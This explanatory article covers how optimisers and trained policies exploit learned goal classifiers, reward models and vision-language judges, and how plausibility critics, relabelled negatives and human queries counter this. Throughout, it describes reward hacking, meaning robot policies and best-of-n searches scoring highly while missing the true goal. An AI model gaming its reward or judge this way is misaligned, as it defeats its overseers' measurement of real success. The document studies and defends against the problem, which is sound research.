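# How optimisers exploit learned goal classifiers and reward models, and what a second plausibility critic can do about it

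## Learned rewards, search and implausible inputs

Many machine-learning systems are given goals that are hard to write as a formula. A programmer cannot define a plug being in its socket in terms of pixels, or a helpful answer in terms of words. Engineers therefore collect examples or human judgements, train a neural network on them to score new inputs, and use a second program to search for actions, designs or texts with high scores. The search sometimes finds inputs that score highly but do not meet the goal. Many of these look unlike anything real, such as an image of static or a scene in which two objects occupy the same space. To catch them, researchers in robotics, engineering design and language modelling have tried adding another learned model that assesses only whether an input looks realistic.

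### Goal classifiers and reward models

A *goal classifier* is a model trained by ordinary supervised learning to estimate the probability that a state or scene meets a stated goal. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021), the goal was for a simulated robot to grasp a cube. The researchers generated 6,400 images in ten sessions, each with 200 pictures of the cube in the robot's hand and 440 of the cube outside it, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The pictures of the cube outside the hand are the *negatives*, which are examples labelled "failure" (or "fake", for the realism judges discussed below).

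A robot can then learn from the classifier's output instead of a hand-written reward. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for robot learning, sets the reward for a state $s$ to $r(s) = \log p(e \mid s)$, where $e$ is the event that the task has succeeded. The logarithm is useful in practice because, as *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out, log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot nears the goal. Other systems apply a cut-off. *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, with a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) explains that its network's probabilities were not always well calibrated, and that without a cut-off, false positives would be rewarded.

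A *reward model* is a learned model that gives a numerical score to a behaviour or a text. (A goal classifier used for training is one kind.) Most reward models for language come from comparisons, which people find easier to make consistently than absolute scores. The method owes much to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. If $R(\sigma)$ is the model's total predicted reward for clip $\sigma$, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

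$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. For a chatbot, the comparison is between two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It determines only the differences between scores, because adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A very high score therefore means nothing by itself. It is a *proxy score*, which has to be distinguished from the *true outcome*, the result of an independent measurement of the goal.

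### What does the searching

An *optimiser* is whatever searches for high scores. Three kinds matter for the cases that follow.

Robots often plan with the cross-entropy method. The planner needs a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. It draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted results and keeps the best few, which *Model Tensor Planning* (2025) calls the elites. It then refits the distribution to the elites and draws again. After several rounds, the distribution narrows around sequences that score well. In the version that *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes, the robot executes only the first action and then plans again, partly to correct for the world model's errors.

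Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions, over many trials to raise the expected sum of rewards, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $\gamma$, usually a little under 1, discounts later rewards. When a planner exploits an error in the learned reward, the error affects one plan, but reinforcement learning can make exploiting it the policy's regular behaviour.

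Best-of-n selection is the simplest of the three. A language model writes $n$ responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the top one, with no further training. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger $n$ raises the chance of finding a strong response, but also of finding one that scores well because of the reward model's mistakes. With $n = 1$, the system is the *reference policy*, the model before reward optimisation. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes how reward rises and the outputs drift away from the reference policy as $n$ grows. Reinforcement learning on language models usually limits the same drift with a *KL penalty*, which grows as the optimised policy's output distribution departs from the reference policy's.

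An *exploit* is an input that a learned scorer rates highly even though it does not meet the intended goal. *Over-optimisation* is the stage when the proxy score keeps rising while the true outcome gets worse.

### Why average accuracy says little about the top score

Suppose a goal classifier is right about 99.9% of scenes, and a planner tries 100,000 scenes, of which only ten meet the goal. The classifier will make about a hundred mistakes, nearly all of them false positives, because nearly all the scenes are failures. If the false positives score as high as the real successes, the planner will pick a false positive about ten times out of eleven. An accurate classifier can therefore still be exploited when a planner searches through many failures for a rare success.

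In the survey's notation, the true value of an output is $u = \hat r + \varepsilon$, where $\hat r$ is the learned score and $\varepsilon$ is the error, so $\varepsilon$ is negative when the model overrates an output. A test on held-out data measures the typical size of $\varepsilon$, but the optimiser's result depends on $\varepsilon$ at the single output where $\hat r$ is largest. Selecting for a high $\hat r$ favours outputs that the model overrates.

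The hypothetical planner draws its scenes from the distribution used to measure the accuracy, but real search also leaves that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, distinguishes the two effects as forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Regressional Goodhart is selection on an imperfect correlation, while extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the correlation no longer exists. The essay treats the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply in that range and data from the ordinary range give little warning.

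Economists and statisticians have long called the selection effect the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the real problem of matching refugees to cities so that more of them find work, and set up the simulation so that no matching could beat random assignment. The standard method, which optimises against a predictive model and then uses predictions to evaluate the result, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. The researchers also showed in theory that the curse can persist when the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and even when a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the choice. The second model cannot correct a bias it shares with the first. The inputs were not bizarre in this case either, because every candidate was an ordinary pairing of a person with a city.

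For language reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, but equally accurate models produced quite different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on prompts from the training set was a substantially better guide to the resulting language model than accuracy on a separate public benchmark. Neither result gives much reason for confidence in the one output that scores highest.

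### Fooling images

The first vivid demonstration used image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that scored as high as possible in each category of networks that recognised handwritten digits or photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Their main optimiser was an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutated an image at random and kept the mutant if the network's confidence went up.

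The digit network misclassified under 1% of real digits. Within 50 generations the search had found, for every digit, unrecognisable images that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The photograph network was harder to fool. When evolution changed pixels one by one, median confidence reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations. With an encoding that favours regular patterns such as symmetry and repetition, it reached 88% after 5,000, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs. The winning image for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but did not show a starfish. Following the network's gradient directly also worked, producing images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

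Two obvious defences had uneven results. The first was averaging three networks with different architectures, but evolved images still fooled the average with at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories. The second was retraining with the fooling images as a separate class. This did not help on digits, even after 15 rounds, but on photographs it cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the results differed because their synthetic patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

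"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" attributes the effect to classifiers only drawing boundaries between categories. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, the region on the "starfish" side of the boundary is vastly larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can be classified with near-certainty while lying far from any photograph. The paper suggests that a model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could discount such cases, but the generative models of 2014 could not handle images of that size.

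### Bayes' rule and the missing factor

Bayes' rule makes the suggestion exact. Let $x$ be an input, say a scene, and $y$ the statement that it meets the goal. Then

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)} \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

The left side is high for scenes that typically occur when the goal has really been met, which are usually what one wants a search to find. The goal classifier supplies only $p(y \mid x)$, and maximising that factor alone ignores how likely $x$ is to occur. Suppose scene A has a classifier score of 0.999 and a probability of one in a trillion, while scene B has a score of 0.9 and a probability of one in a million. A has the higher classifier score, but the product is about 900,000 times larger for B.

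A *plausibility critic* is a second learned model that stands in for $p(x)$ and estimates whether an input resembles real or trusted data, regardless of its goal score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, so in practice the critic appears as an extra term in the score or as a limit that candidates must satisfy. The extra term also discourages inputs with small $p(x)$, where the classifier's estimate of $p(y \mid x)$ is least reliable because the training data contained few or no such inputs. However, a critic that measures resemblance to past data also gives low scores to good solutions that are new.

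Image synthesis tried the idea early. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, did not search over pixels. They took a generator, a network trained to turn short numerical codes into realistic images, and searched over the codes:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \big(\Phi(G(c)) - \lambda \lVert c \rVert\big),$$

where $G(c)$ is the image drawn from code $c$, $\Phi$ is the classifier's response and the last term keeps codes small. Since the search could reach only what the generator could draw, it produced images that looked almost real. A higher classifier response did not make for a more recognisable picture, though: they found no correlation between the two.

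Later that year, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) built the Bayes decomposition into the search. Each step moves the image slightly towards a generic realistic image, towards higher classifier confidence, and in a random direction, with a separate weight for each. Setting the realism and noise weights to zero reduces the search to the methods that produce fooling images. In the paper's experiments, separately chosen weights worked better than the equal weights that Bayes' rule prescribes. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the realism model. One that worked directly on pixels captured the data poorly, and the best images came from searching the generator's codes and using the generator as part of the realism model.

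### What a discriminator measures

Few later systems estimate $p(x)$ outright. The common substitute is a discriminator, a classifier trained to separate real examples from fakes. (The name comes from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator and a discriminator against each other.) With equal numbers of real examples and negatives, the ideal discriminator outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{neg}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{neg}}(x)}.$$

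*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) derives this "density ratio trick" from Bayes' rule. A discriminator's output therefore indicates how much more common an input is among the real examples than among the particular negatives used in training. Recovering $p(x)$ requires multiplying this ratio by the density of the negatives, as *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, so the negatives' density must be known.

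The choice of negatives therefore decides what the critic can detect. A critic trained on real kitchen scenes and on fakes in which cups hover in mid-air will give hovering cups low scores. But a cup sunk halfway into the table appears in neither group, so the training data don't determine the ratio there and the network's output is extrapolation. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) identifies this kind of mismatch as a source of serious error in a related method, which trains estimators on samples from one pair of distributions and then evaluates them elsewhere. An optimiser creates the same mismatch whenever it reaches inputs outside both groups.

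Fakes that are too easy to spot cause a different failure, because a classifier can separate photographs from static perfectly without encoding anything about how realistic a near-photograph is. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers estimate the density ratio between two distributions well when their divergence is under about 20 nats (a unit of information), but often very badly beyond that. More data barely helps, because error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

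The fooling-image experiments show how a critic can depend on the negative examples it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the photograph network with a class for fooling images, then gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred by hand with the same pattern-making encoding. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the signature of the encoding, which is useful as long as the optimiser keeps using that encoding. A critic is also a learned model, so a strong enough search may find exploits in it too.

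### Implausible exploits and plausible failures

A delivery firm might use a goal classifier to check from a photograph that a parcel is on the customer's doorstep. If the classifier accepts an image of the parcel hanging in the air in front of the door, that image is an *implausible exploit*. If it accepts an ordinary photograph of the parcel on the neighbour's doorstep, that photograph is a *plausible failure*, an exploit that is fully realistic but still misses the goal.

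In terms of Bayes' rule, the hovering parcel has a very low $p(x)$, so a good critic can reject it without knowing anything about the delivery. The parcel next door has a normal $p(x)$ and the error is entirely in $p(y \mid x)$, so improving the critic cannot fix it. Robots fail in the same way when they handle the wrong object, and *CriticHack* (2026) observes that a reward model's aggregate accuracy does not reveal this failure.

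What a plausibility critic can detect depends partly on what it takes as input. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Any single frame of such a rally is normal Pong, so a critic that judged frames individually would pass all of them, while one that judged several minutes of play at once might well flag the repetition as implausible.

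## Robot goal classifiers fooled by the policies trained on them

In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published three papers on teaching robots from pictures of success instead of hand-written rewards. In all three, they had to deal with policies that exploit the goal classifier. They kept a single classifier and changed the examples it learned from, rather than adding a plausibility critic.

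### A goal inferred from five pictures

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* set out to reduce the number of labelled images that each new task needs. Its method was meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn another from very little data. For arranging pairs of objects on a table, the researchers prepared 122 tasks, each with about 25 pictures of success and 45 of failure. Training searched for starting parameters $\theta$ from which one step of gradient descent on five successes,

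$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathcal{L}\big(1, f(o_k;\theta)\big),$$

yields a classifier that also recognises failures. Here $o_k$ is a picture, $f$ the predicted probability of success, $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss and $\alpha$ the step size. For a new task, the user supplies five pictures of success and no failures at all.

A real robot arm then planned with the inferred classifier, which scored images predicted by a world model. The researchers tried 20 arrangements of unfamiliar objects and sorted the failures by cause. They blamed the classifier if it accepted a final image that was not a success or rejected a correct plan. Otherwise they blamed the planner, for instance when the world model predicted a success that did not happen. The planner accounted for about half of the failures on single arrangements. When the world model wrongly predicts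 success, the predicted image may show the goal, in which case even a perfect goal classifier would approve the plan.

Policies more clearly exploited the classifier itself in simulation, where they learned to push a string of pearls into a shape shown in five pictures. They finished at a median distance of 0.27 from the target shape, compared with 0.16 for policies trained on the true distance. On most of the tasks with poor results, the policy had still raised the classifier's score. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the classifier's errors, and suggested collecting those errors as new negatives and retraining.

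The same method did better in a simulated navigation game, where the agent reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials. Rewarding similarity to the example pictures instead gave a success rate of at most 44.0%. Five pictures can therefore convey a goal well enough to be useful while still leaving errors that an optimiser can exploit.

### Adding the policy's own states as negatives

The basic way to train a policy on a goal classifier has four steps:

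1. An engineer trains the classifier on images of success and failure. The failures may come from letting the robot move at random.
2. The robot runs its current policy and records what its camera sees.
3. The classifier scores each recorded image, and the logarithm of its output becomes the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards higher rewards, and the process returns to step 2.

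The classifier stops learning after step 1, but the policy keeps producing new kinds of images. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method, VICE, that repeats step 1 in every round, using the policy's latest states as the negatives. If the policy finds an exploit in one round, that exploit is among the negatives in the next, so its score should drop.

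The classifier in VICE is a discriminator of a particular form. For a state $s$ and action $a$, it outputs

$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes the action and $p_\theta$ is the part that training adjusts. The reward is $\log D_\theta - \log(1 - D_\theta)$, which simplifies to $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first term is the learned goal score, and the second encourages the policy to keep its actions varied.

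Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the same success examples and on states from a random policy. They used three simulated tasks, with 500 to 10,000 success examples each, and measured the final distance to the goal over five trials. VICE reduced the average distance from 0.35 to 0.20 in a small maze, and from 0.25 to 0.09 for a robot arm pushing a cylinder. The largest difference was for a four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. Its average final distance was 2.71 with the fixed classifier, which meant almost no progress, and 0.64 with VICE.

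VICE even beat a reward based on the true goal in the crawling and pushing tasks. That reward was 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else, so a policy that had never reached the region got no signal to learn from. A classifier's output can rise gradually as the policy approaches the goal. This complicates the comparison with a fixed classifier, which may fail because it gives the policy too little guidance or because the policy exploits it. Final distances do not show which cause was responsible.

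### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

VICE was hard to use on a physical robot because it needed millions of samples and many success images. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* adapted it to reuse old experience and added a little human labelling during training. At fixed intervals, the system picks one image recorded since the last query, and a person labels it as a success or a failure.

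Active learning usually means asking about the example on which the classifier is least certain, but the researchers found that this worked poorly. They asked instead about the image with the *highest* predicted probability of success. A policy is trained to get high scores, so it can exploit only false positives, which must be among the images that the classifier accepts, and the classifier doesn't need to be accurate everywhere to prevent this.

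When the person labels an image a success, the combined method adds it to the positive examples. It doesn't need to add failures to the negatives, because VICE already treats every recorded state as a negative. The researchers also trained the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match, which made its output change more smoothly between failure and success.

They tested four versions on a real arm with a camera, starting from 80 success images per task. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, and the person answered 25 to 75 questions, fewer than one for every 200 time steps. The success rates over ten trials were:

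| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Human labels without VICE | VICE with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into a free slot on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Neither remedy was reliable alone. VICE has plenty of negatives, but its only examples of success are the original 80 pictures. The few dozen labels used in the other remedy cover very little of what the robot sees. Ten trials per task is also a small sample.

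The simulated experiments suggest that exploitation may not explain every failure of the fixed classifier. On a door-opening task, the classifier failed in four of five runs, but so did a reward computed from the true state of the door, which no policy could fool. That reward arrived only at the goal, so it was too sparse to learn from, as in the VICE experiments.

### When successes become negatives

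VICE labels everything the policy does as failure. This is harmless while the policy is bad, but once the policy starts to succeed, some of the images labelled as failures show the goal. With human queries added, the same image can be used as both a positive and a negative example, because VICE still draws it from the robot's records as a negative after a person has confirmed it as a success.

In theory the damage is limited. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states, and a fraction $q$ of the policy's states are successes that look just like the examples. By the discriminator formula of the previous section, the ideal output for a success is $1/(1+q)$, which falls from 1 to 0.5 as the policy improves from never succeeding to always succeeding. The ideal output for a failure stays at 0, so successes still rank above failures. But a real network with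 limited examples can also reduce its training error by learning incidental details that set the original examples apart, such as the lighting in those pictures. It then gives a low reward to a real success without those details.

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in a closely related method. Adversarial imitation learning trains a discriminator to distinguish an agent's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations, and rewards the agent for passing as the expert. Their agents followed written instructions in a simple grid world, such as putting a green ball next to a red key. As a diagnostic, they used the true outcome to remove the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples, but never showed that outcome to the agent.

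This one change raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% on a task that required going to a named object, with about 2,000 demonstrations. On the ball-and-key task, it raised the rate from 26.9% to 66.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations, but the gain shrank to a few points with 64 times as many. Mislabelled successes therefore did the most harm when examples were scarce, as they usually are in robotics. The experiment did not test VICE, but VICE labels its negatives in the same way.

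Removing successes by hand requires knowing the true outcome of each episode, which a learned reward is supposed to make unnecessary. For agents that can follow many instructions, Żołna and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the agent's episode but swapping its instruction for a random different one. An agent that correctly picked up a box has almost certainly failed at "go to the yellow key", so the episode with its new instruction can safely be used as a negative example.

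The drawback is that the discriminator no longer receives the agent's behaviour with its real instruction, and the agent might exploit that gap. The researchers tried two additional discriminators as a safeguard. One learned to tell complete demonstrations from truncated ones. Combined with the swapped instructions, it brought all three main tasks above 96% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

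The other safeguard was close to a plausibility critic. It compared the agent's behaviour with the expert's without seeing the instruction, so it judged only whether the agent acted like an expert pursuing *some* goal. Its results were mixed. In one variant, the main discriminator had learned from expert episodes alone and the agent seemed to exploit it, reaching only 53.1% on the ball-and-key type of task despite having the full set of demonstrations. Adding the instruction-blind discriminator raised this to 78.5%, while adding the one that detected unfinished episodes raised it to 99.6%. With the smallest set of demonstrations, the instruction-blind discriminator reduced success on that type of task from 91.0% to 37.6%. Żołna and colleagues suspected the original problem, that the agent's successes were among this discriminator's negative examples too. A plausibility critic that keeps learning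 from the optimiser's output may have the same problem.

### Why false positives usually cost more

A stricter classifier makes fewer false positives and more false negatives. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* that this trade-off is usually worthwhile. A false positive rewards the policy for reaching a state that misses the goal, so the policy learns to return to that state. A false negative leaves a success unrewarded, but the policy can still learn as long as some other successful states are rewarded, although it may learn more slowly and end up less efficient.

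They checked this with a simulated arm that had to reach a point. In some runs they randomly changed a share of the negative rewards to positive, and in others they changed positive rewards to negative. The arm learned even when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as the share of false positives grew.

Part of the difference arises because successes are rare. With 9,900 failures and 100 successes, a 10% error rate adds 990 undeserved rewards but withholds only 10 deserved ones. The experiment probably understates the harm of false positives that a policy can exploit, because its errors are random. Random errors are equally likely on every failure, so the true goal still has the highest average reward. A classifier tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of image, and a policy can keep returning to that kind of image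 throughout training.

Lin and colleagues took the argument to its limit with a reward that is positive only if the camera image matches the goal image exactly. This reward has no false positives, but a robot would almost never earn it. They therefore used relabelling, in which the training algorithm sometimes treats the image that the robot reached as though it had been the goal. They also discarded negative rewards when the policy's value estimates suggested that the robot was already at the goal.

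Requiring an exact match can delay success by only a limited number of steps. Let $t_1$ be the fewest steps to any state that counts as success, and $d$ the most steps needed to get from one such state to another. The best policy under the exact-match reward succeeds within $t_1 + d$ steps. In a simulated rope-pushing task, policies trained on this reward did nearly as well as those trained on the rope's true position. Policies trained on three learned measures of image similarity failed to reach reasonable accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the policies exploiting those measures. The exact-match method needs a picture of the exact end state, so it suits "make the rope look like this" better than "put the book in any free slot".

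The apparent conflict with the grid-world results, where false negatives were severely harmful, is explained by which successes lose their reward. Random errors leave many successes rewarded. In adversarial training, all of the agent's successes are added to the classifier's negative examples, and their number grows as the agent improves, so eventually there may be no well-rewarded successes left to learn from.

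### Vision-language models as judges

By 2026, many researchers had stopped training a classifier for each task. Instead, they gave a video of the robot and a sentence describing the goal to a *vision-language model*, a large model trained on images and text from the internet, and used its output to judge whether the robot had succeeded. Such a model is trained on far more than 80 pictures of mugs, but policies still exploit it.

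In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and fit it in place, with a learned model's predictions of success as the only reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The model tended to predict success too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut. An arm holding a nut is an ordinary sight in this task, so these exploits were plausible failures that a plausibility critic would not flag.

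Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training begins. It works from a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation. The researchers cut each demonstration off at every time step, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second vision-language model looks at the mistakes that the current instruction causes and proposes a new wording. The new wording replaces the old if it improves

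$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it accepts. The weights follow the reasoning about false positives to an extreme. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search does sometimes get stuck there, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the best result.

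On a can-moving task, the rewritten instruction cut false positives on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to zero, but correct acceptances also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The policies still improved. Across four simulated tasks, success rates rose by up to 40% over the same model with its original instruction. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the gain was 20% after about 100 episodes, which matched the result of training on the true outcome. Some of the successful instructions contained obvious errors, such as one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model identified it as red.

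The weakness is that all the negatives are early parts of *successful* demonstrations. They train the judge to wait until the end but don't show anything that a struggling or exploiting policy might do. The instruction also stays fixed during training, like the classifier in the basic loop. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction could overfit to the few demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

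### Training the judge on failed attempts

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, retrained the judge instead. They taught an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to describe what had changed at each step of a robot video, and then estimate progress towards the goal on a scale from -100 to 100. They deliberately included poor attempts in the training data. In simulation, they inserted random actions into expert demonstrations. For real videos, they played segments backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work, and lowered the progress labels to match.

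Robots that began with random movements then trained on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real arm, with SOLE-R1 as their only reward. They reached success rates of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 as the reward they did so on seven, and with Gemini on five. Both are general-purpose models from 2025, so the comparison does not show how newer ones would do. RoboReward and Robometer, two models built to score robot videos, produced almost no success outside one simulator.

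Comparing *perceived success*, the highest progress the judge reported, with true success helps show why training failed. Low values of both mean the reward was too flat or noisy to guide the robot. High perceived success with low true success means the policy exploited the judge. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly because policies exploited them. When SOLE-R1 failed, it more often correctly reported low progress but gave the robot too little guidance to improve.

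Schroeder and colleagues removed parts of the judge's training, which showed where its resistance to exploitation came from. Without the poor attempts, exploitation increased substantially because scenes that merely looked close to the goal received inflated scores. Exploitation also increased without the general exercises in spatial and temporal reasoning. Without the written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier and the robots learned less, but they did not fool the judge more.

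SOLE-R1 fell short of 50% on 16 tasks, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that policies can exploit it in unfamiliar conditions. They found that all the judges they examined missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when an object was near or lined up with its target but not yet in place. These errors can all occur in perfectly realistic video.

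## Placing objects with a goal classifier and a scene-realism discriminator

The Berkeley researchers kept a single classifier and changed its examples. *Predicting Stable Configurations for Semantic Placement of Novel Objects* (Paxton, Xie and colleagues, 2021) instead gave a robot planner a goal classifier and a separate plausibility critic. It is the clearest early test of what a second critic adds, because it compares the planner with and without that critic.

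### The task and the three networks

The robot views a table or kitchen counter through one depth camera, which records a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces. A separate program assigns each point to an object. The user chooses an object to move, an "anchor" object that stays put, and a relation between them, such as "left of". The objects may all be new to the robot. The planner must find a displacement $\delta$, a shift in three dimensions plus a turn about the vertical axis, after which the relation holds and the object stays where the robot leaves it.

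The goal classifier is a *relation classifier*, which takes the point clouds of the two objects and estimates the probability of each of nine relations. The researchers trained it on simulated scenes, where they could compute the correct labels from the objects' known geometry. It receives no information about the table or anything else nearby, so a mug hovering beside a box can count as "left of" the box just as well as a mug standing there. This isn't strictly wrong, because the relation doesn't require the mug to rest on something, even though the user also wanted that.

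A *scene discriminator* adds the missing condition. It takes the moved object and everything within half a metre of the proposed position, and outputs a realism score $f$ between 0 and 1. The simulator had let the objects come to rest, so all the training scenes were stable and the researchers had to create negative examples. They shifted one object by 2 to 15 centimetres in a random direction, which usually left it floating or overlapping something else.

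The third network, a *pose prior*, provides starting points for the search. It takes the objects, the scene and the requested relation, and outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over possible positions.

### The planning objective and the search

Paxton and colleagues combined the two scores in one cost:

$$c(\delta) = \lambda_f \lVert 1 - f(x_i \oplus \delta, Z') \rVert + \lambda_\rho \lVert p_\rho(x_i \oplus \delta, x_j) - \rho_{ij} \rVert.$$

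Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the point clouds of the moved object and the anchor, $x_i \oplus \delta$ is the object after the displacement $\delta$, and $Z'$ is the resulting scene. The relation classifier outputs $p_\rho$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the relation the user asked for. The weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_\rho$ set the balance between realism and the relation.

A candidate's realism score must also exceed a minimum $\epsilon_f$, and the probability of the requested relation must exceed a minimum $\epsilon_\rho$. The new position must be visible to the camera, since neither score means much in a region the camera has not recorded.

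The planner looks for the cheapest displacement with a variant of the cross-entropy method:

1. It draws a displacement from the pose prior.
2. It moves the object's points accordingly, which gives an imagined scene, and computes both scores.
3. It discards the candidate unless all three conditions hold, and repeats the first two steps until it has a full batch (100 in the experiments) or runs out of time.
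4. It computes the cost of every surviving candidate, refits its sampling distribution to the cheapest few, and returns to step 2 with draws from that distribution instead of the prior.

After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the cheapest displacement it has found, or nothing if no candidate passed.

### What happened without the discriminator

The researchers compared five versions of the planner on 100 simulated kitchen scenes with objects that were not in the training set. Each scene came with a random request to put one object in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another. Some requests were impossible, for instance because the goal position lay off the edge of the table. One version used the pose prior as its cost in place of the discriminator, and another took only the mean of the prior. The numbers of scenes were:

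| Planner | Found relation | Found realistic | "Successful" | Stable pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner, $\lambda_f = 100$ | 93 | 87 | 84 | 71 |
| Full planner, $\lambda_f = 1$ | 94 | 81 | 78 | 67 |
| No discriminator | 100 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Pose prior as cost | 99 | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| Mean of pose prior only | 96 | 27 | 27 | 39 |

Only the last column is a physical measurement. The simulator released the object at the planned pose, and the researchers counted the pose as stable if the object's centre then moved less than 5 cm.

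The "found realistic" column is almost certainly the discriminator's own score. The planning algorithm defines a pose as realistic when $f$ exceeds its threshold, and Paxton and colleagues refer to "perceived success rates" in discussing these results. The "successful" column appears to require a pose that is realistic in this sense and satisfies the relation. By that measure, the discriminator raised success from 3 scenes to 84, but the full planner was optimising the same score used to judge realism. The stable-pose column is a fairer comparison, with a rise from 25 scenes to 71. That is still a large gain, although using the pose prior as the cost reached 42 without a discriminator.

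The first column is also a proxy score, since it seems to record what the relation classifier accepted. On separate test scenes, the classifier's F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) was 0.91 for "left of" and 0.93 for "right of", but only 0.76 for "in front of" and 0.65 for "behind". The comparison therefore doesn't show how many of the 71 stable objects were where the user wanted them. An object standing securely on the wrong side of its anchor would count as stable and look plausible, but fail the user's goal.

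The table also contains a sign that the search exploited the discriminator. In the three versions that did not search against it, more objects stayed put than the discriminator accepted as realistic (25 against 3, 42 against 6, and 39 against 27). A lenient definition of stability may explain part of that gap, because an object hovering 3 cm above the counter looks unrealistic but can drop into place and count as stable. In the two versions that did search against the discriminator, it accepted more poses than were stable. It accepted 87 in the full planner, and at least 16 of them were unstable. The winner's curse would produce this reversal.

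### Errors in the realism score

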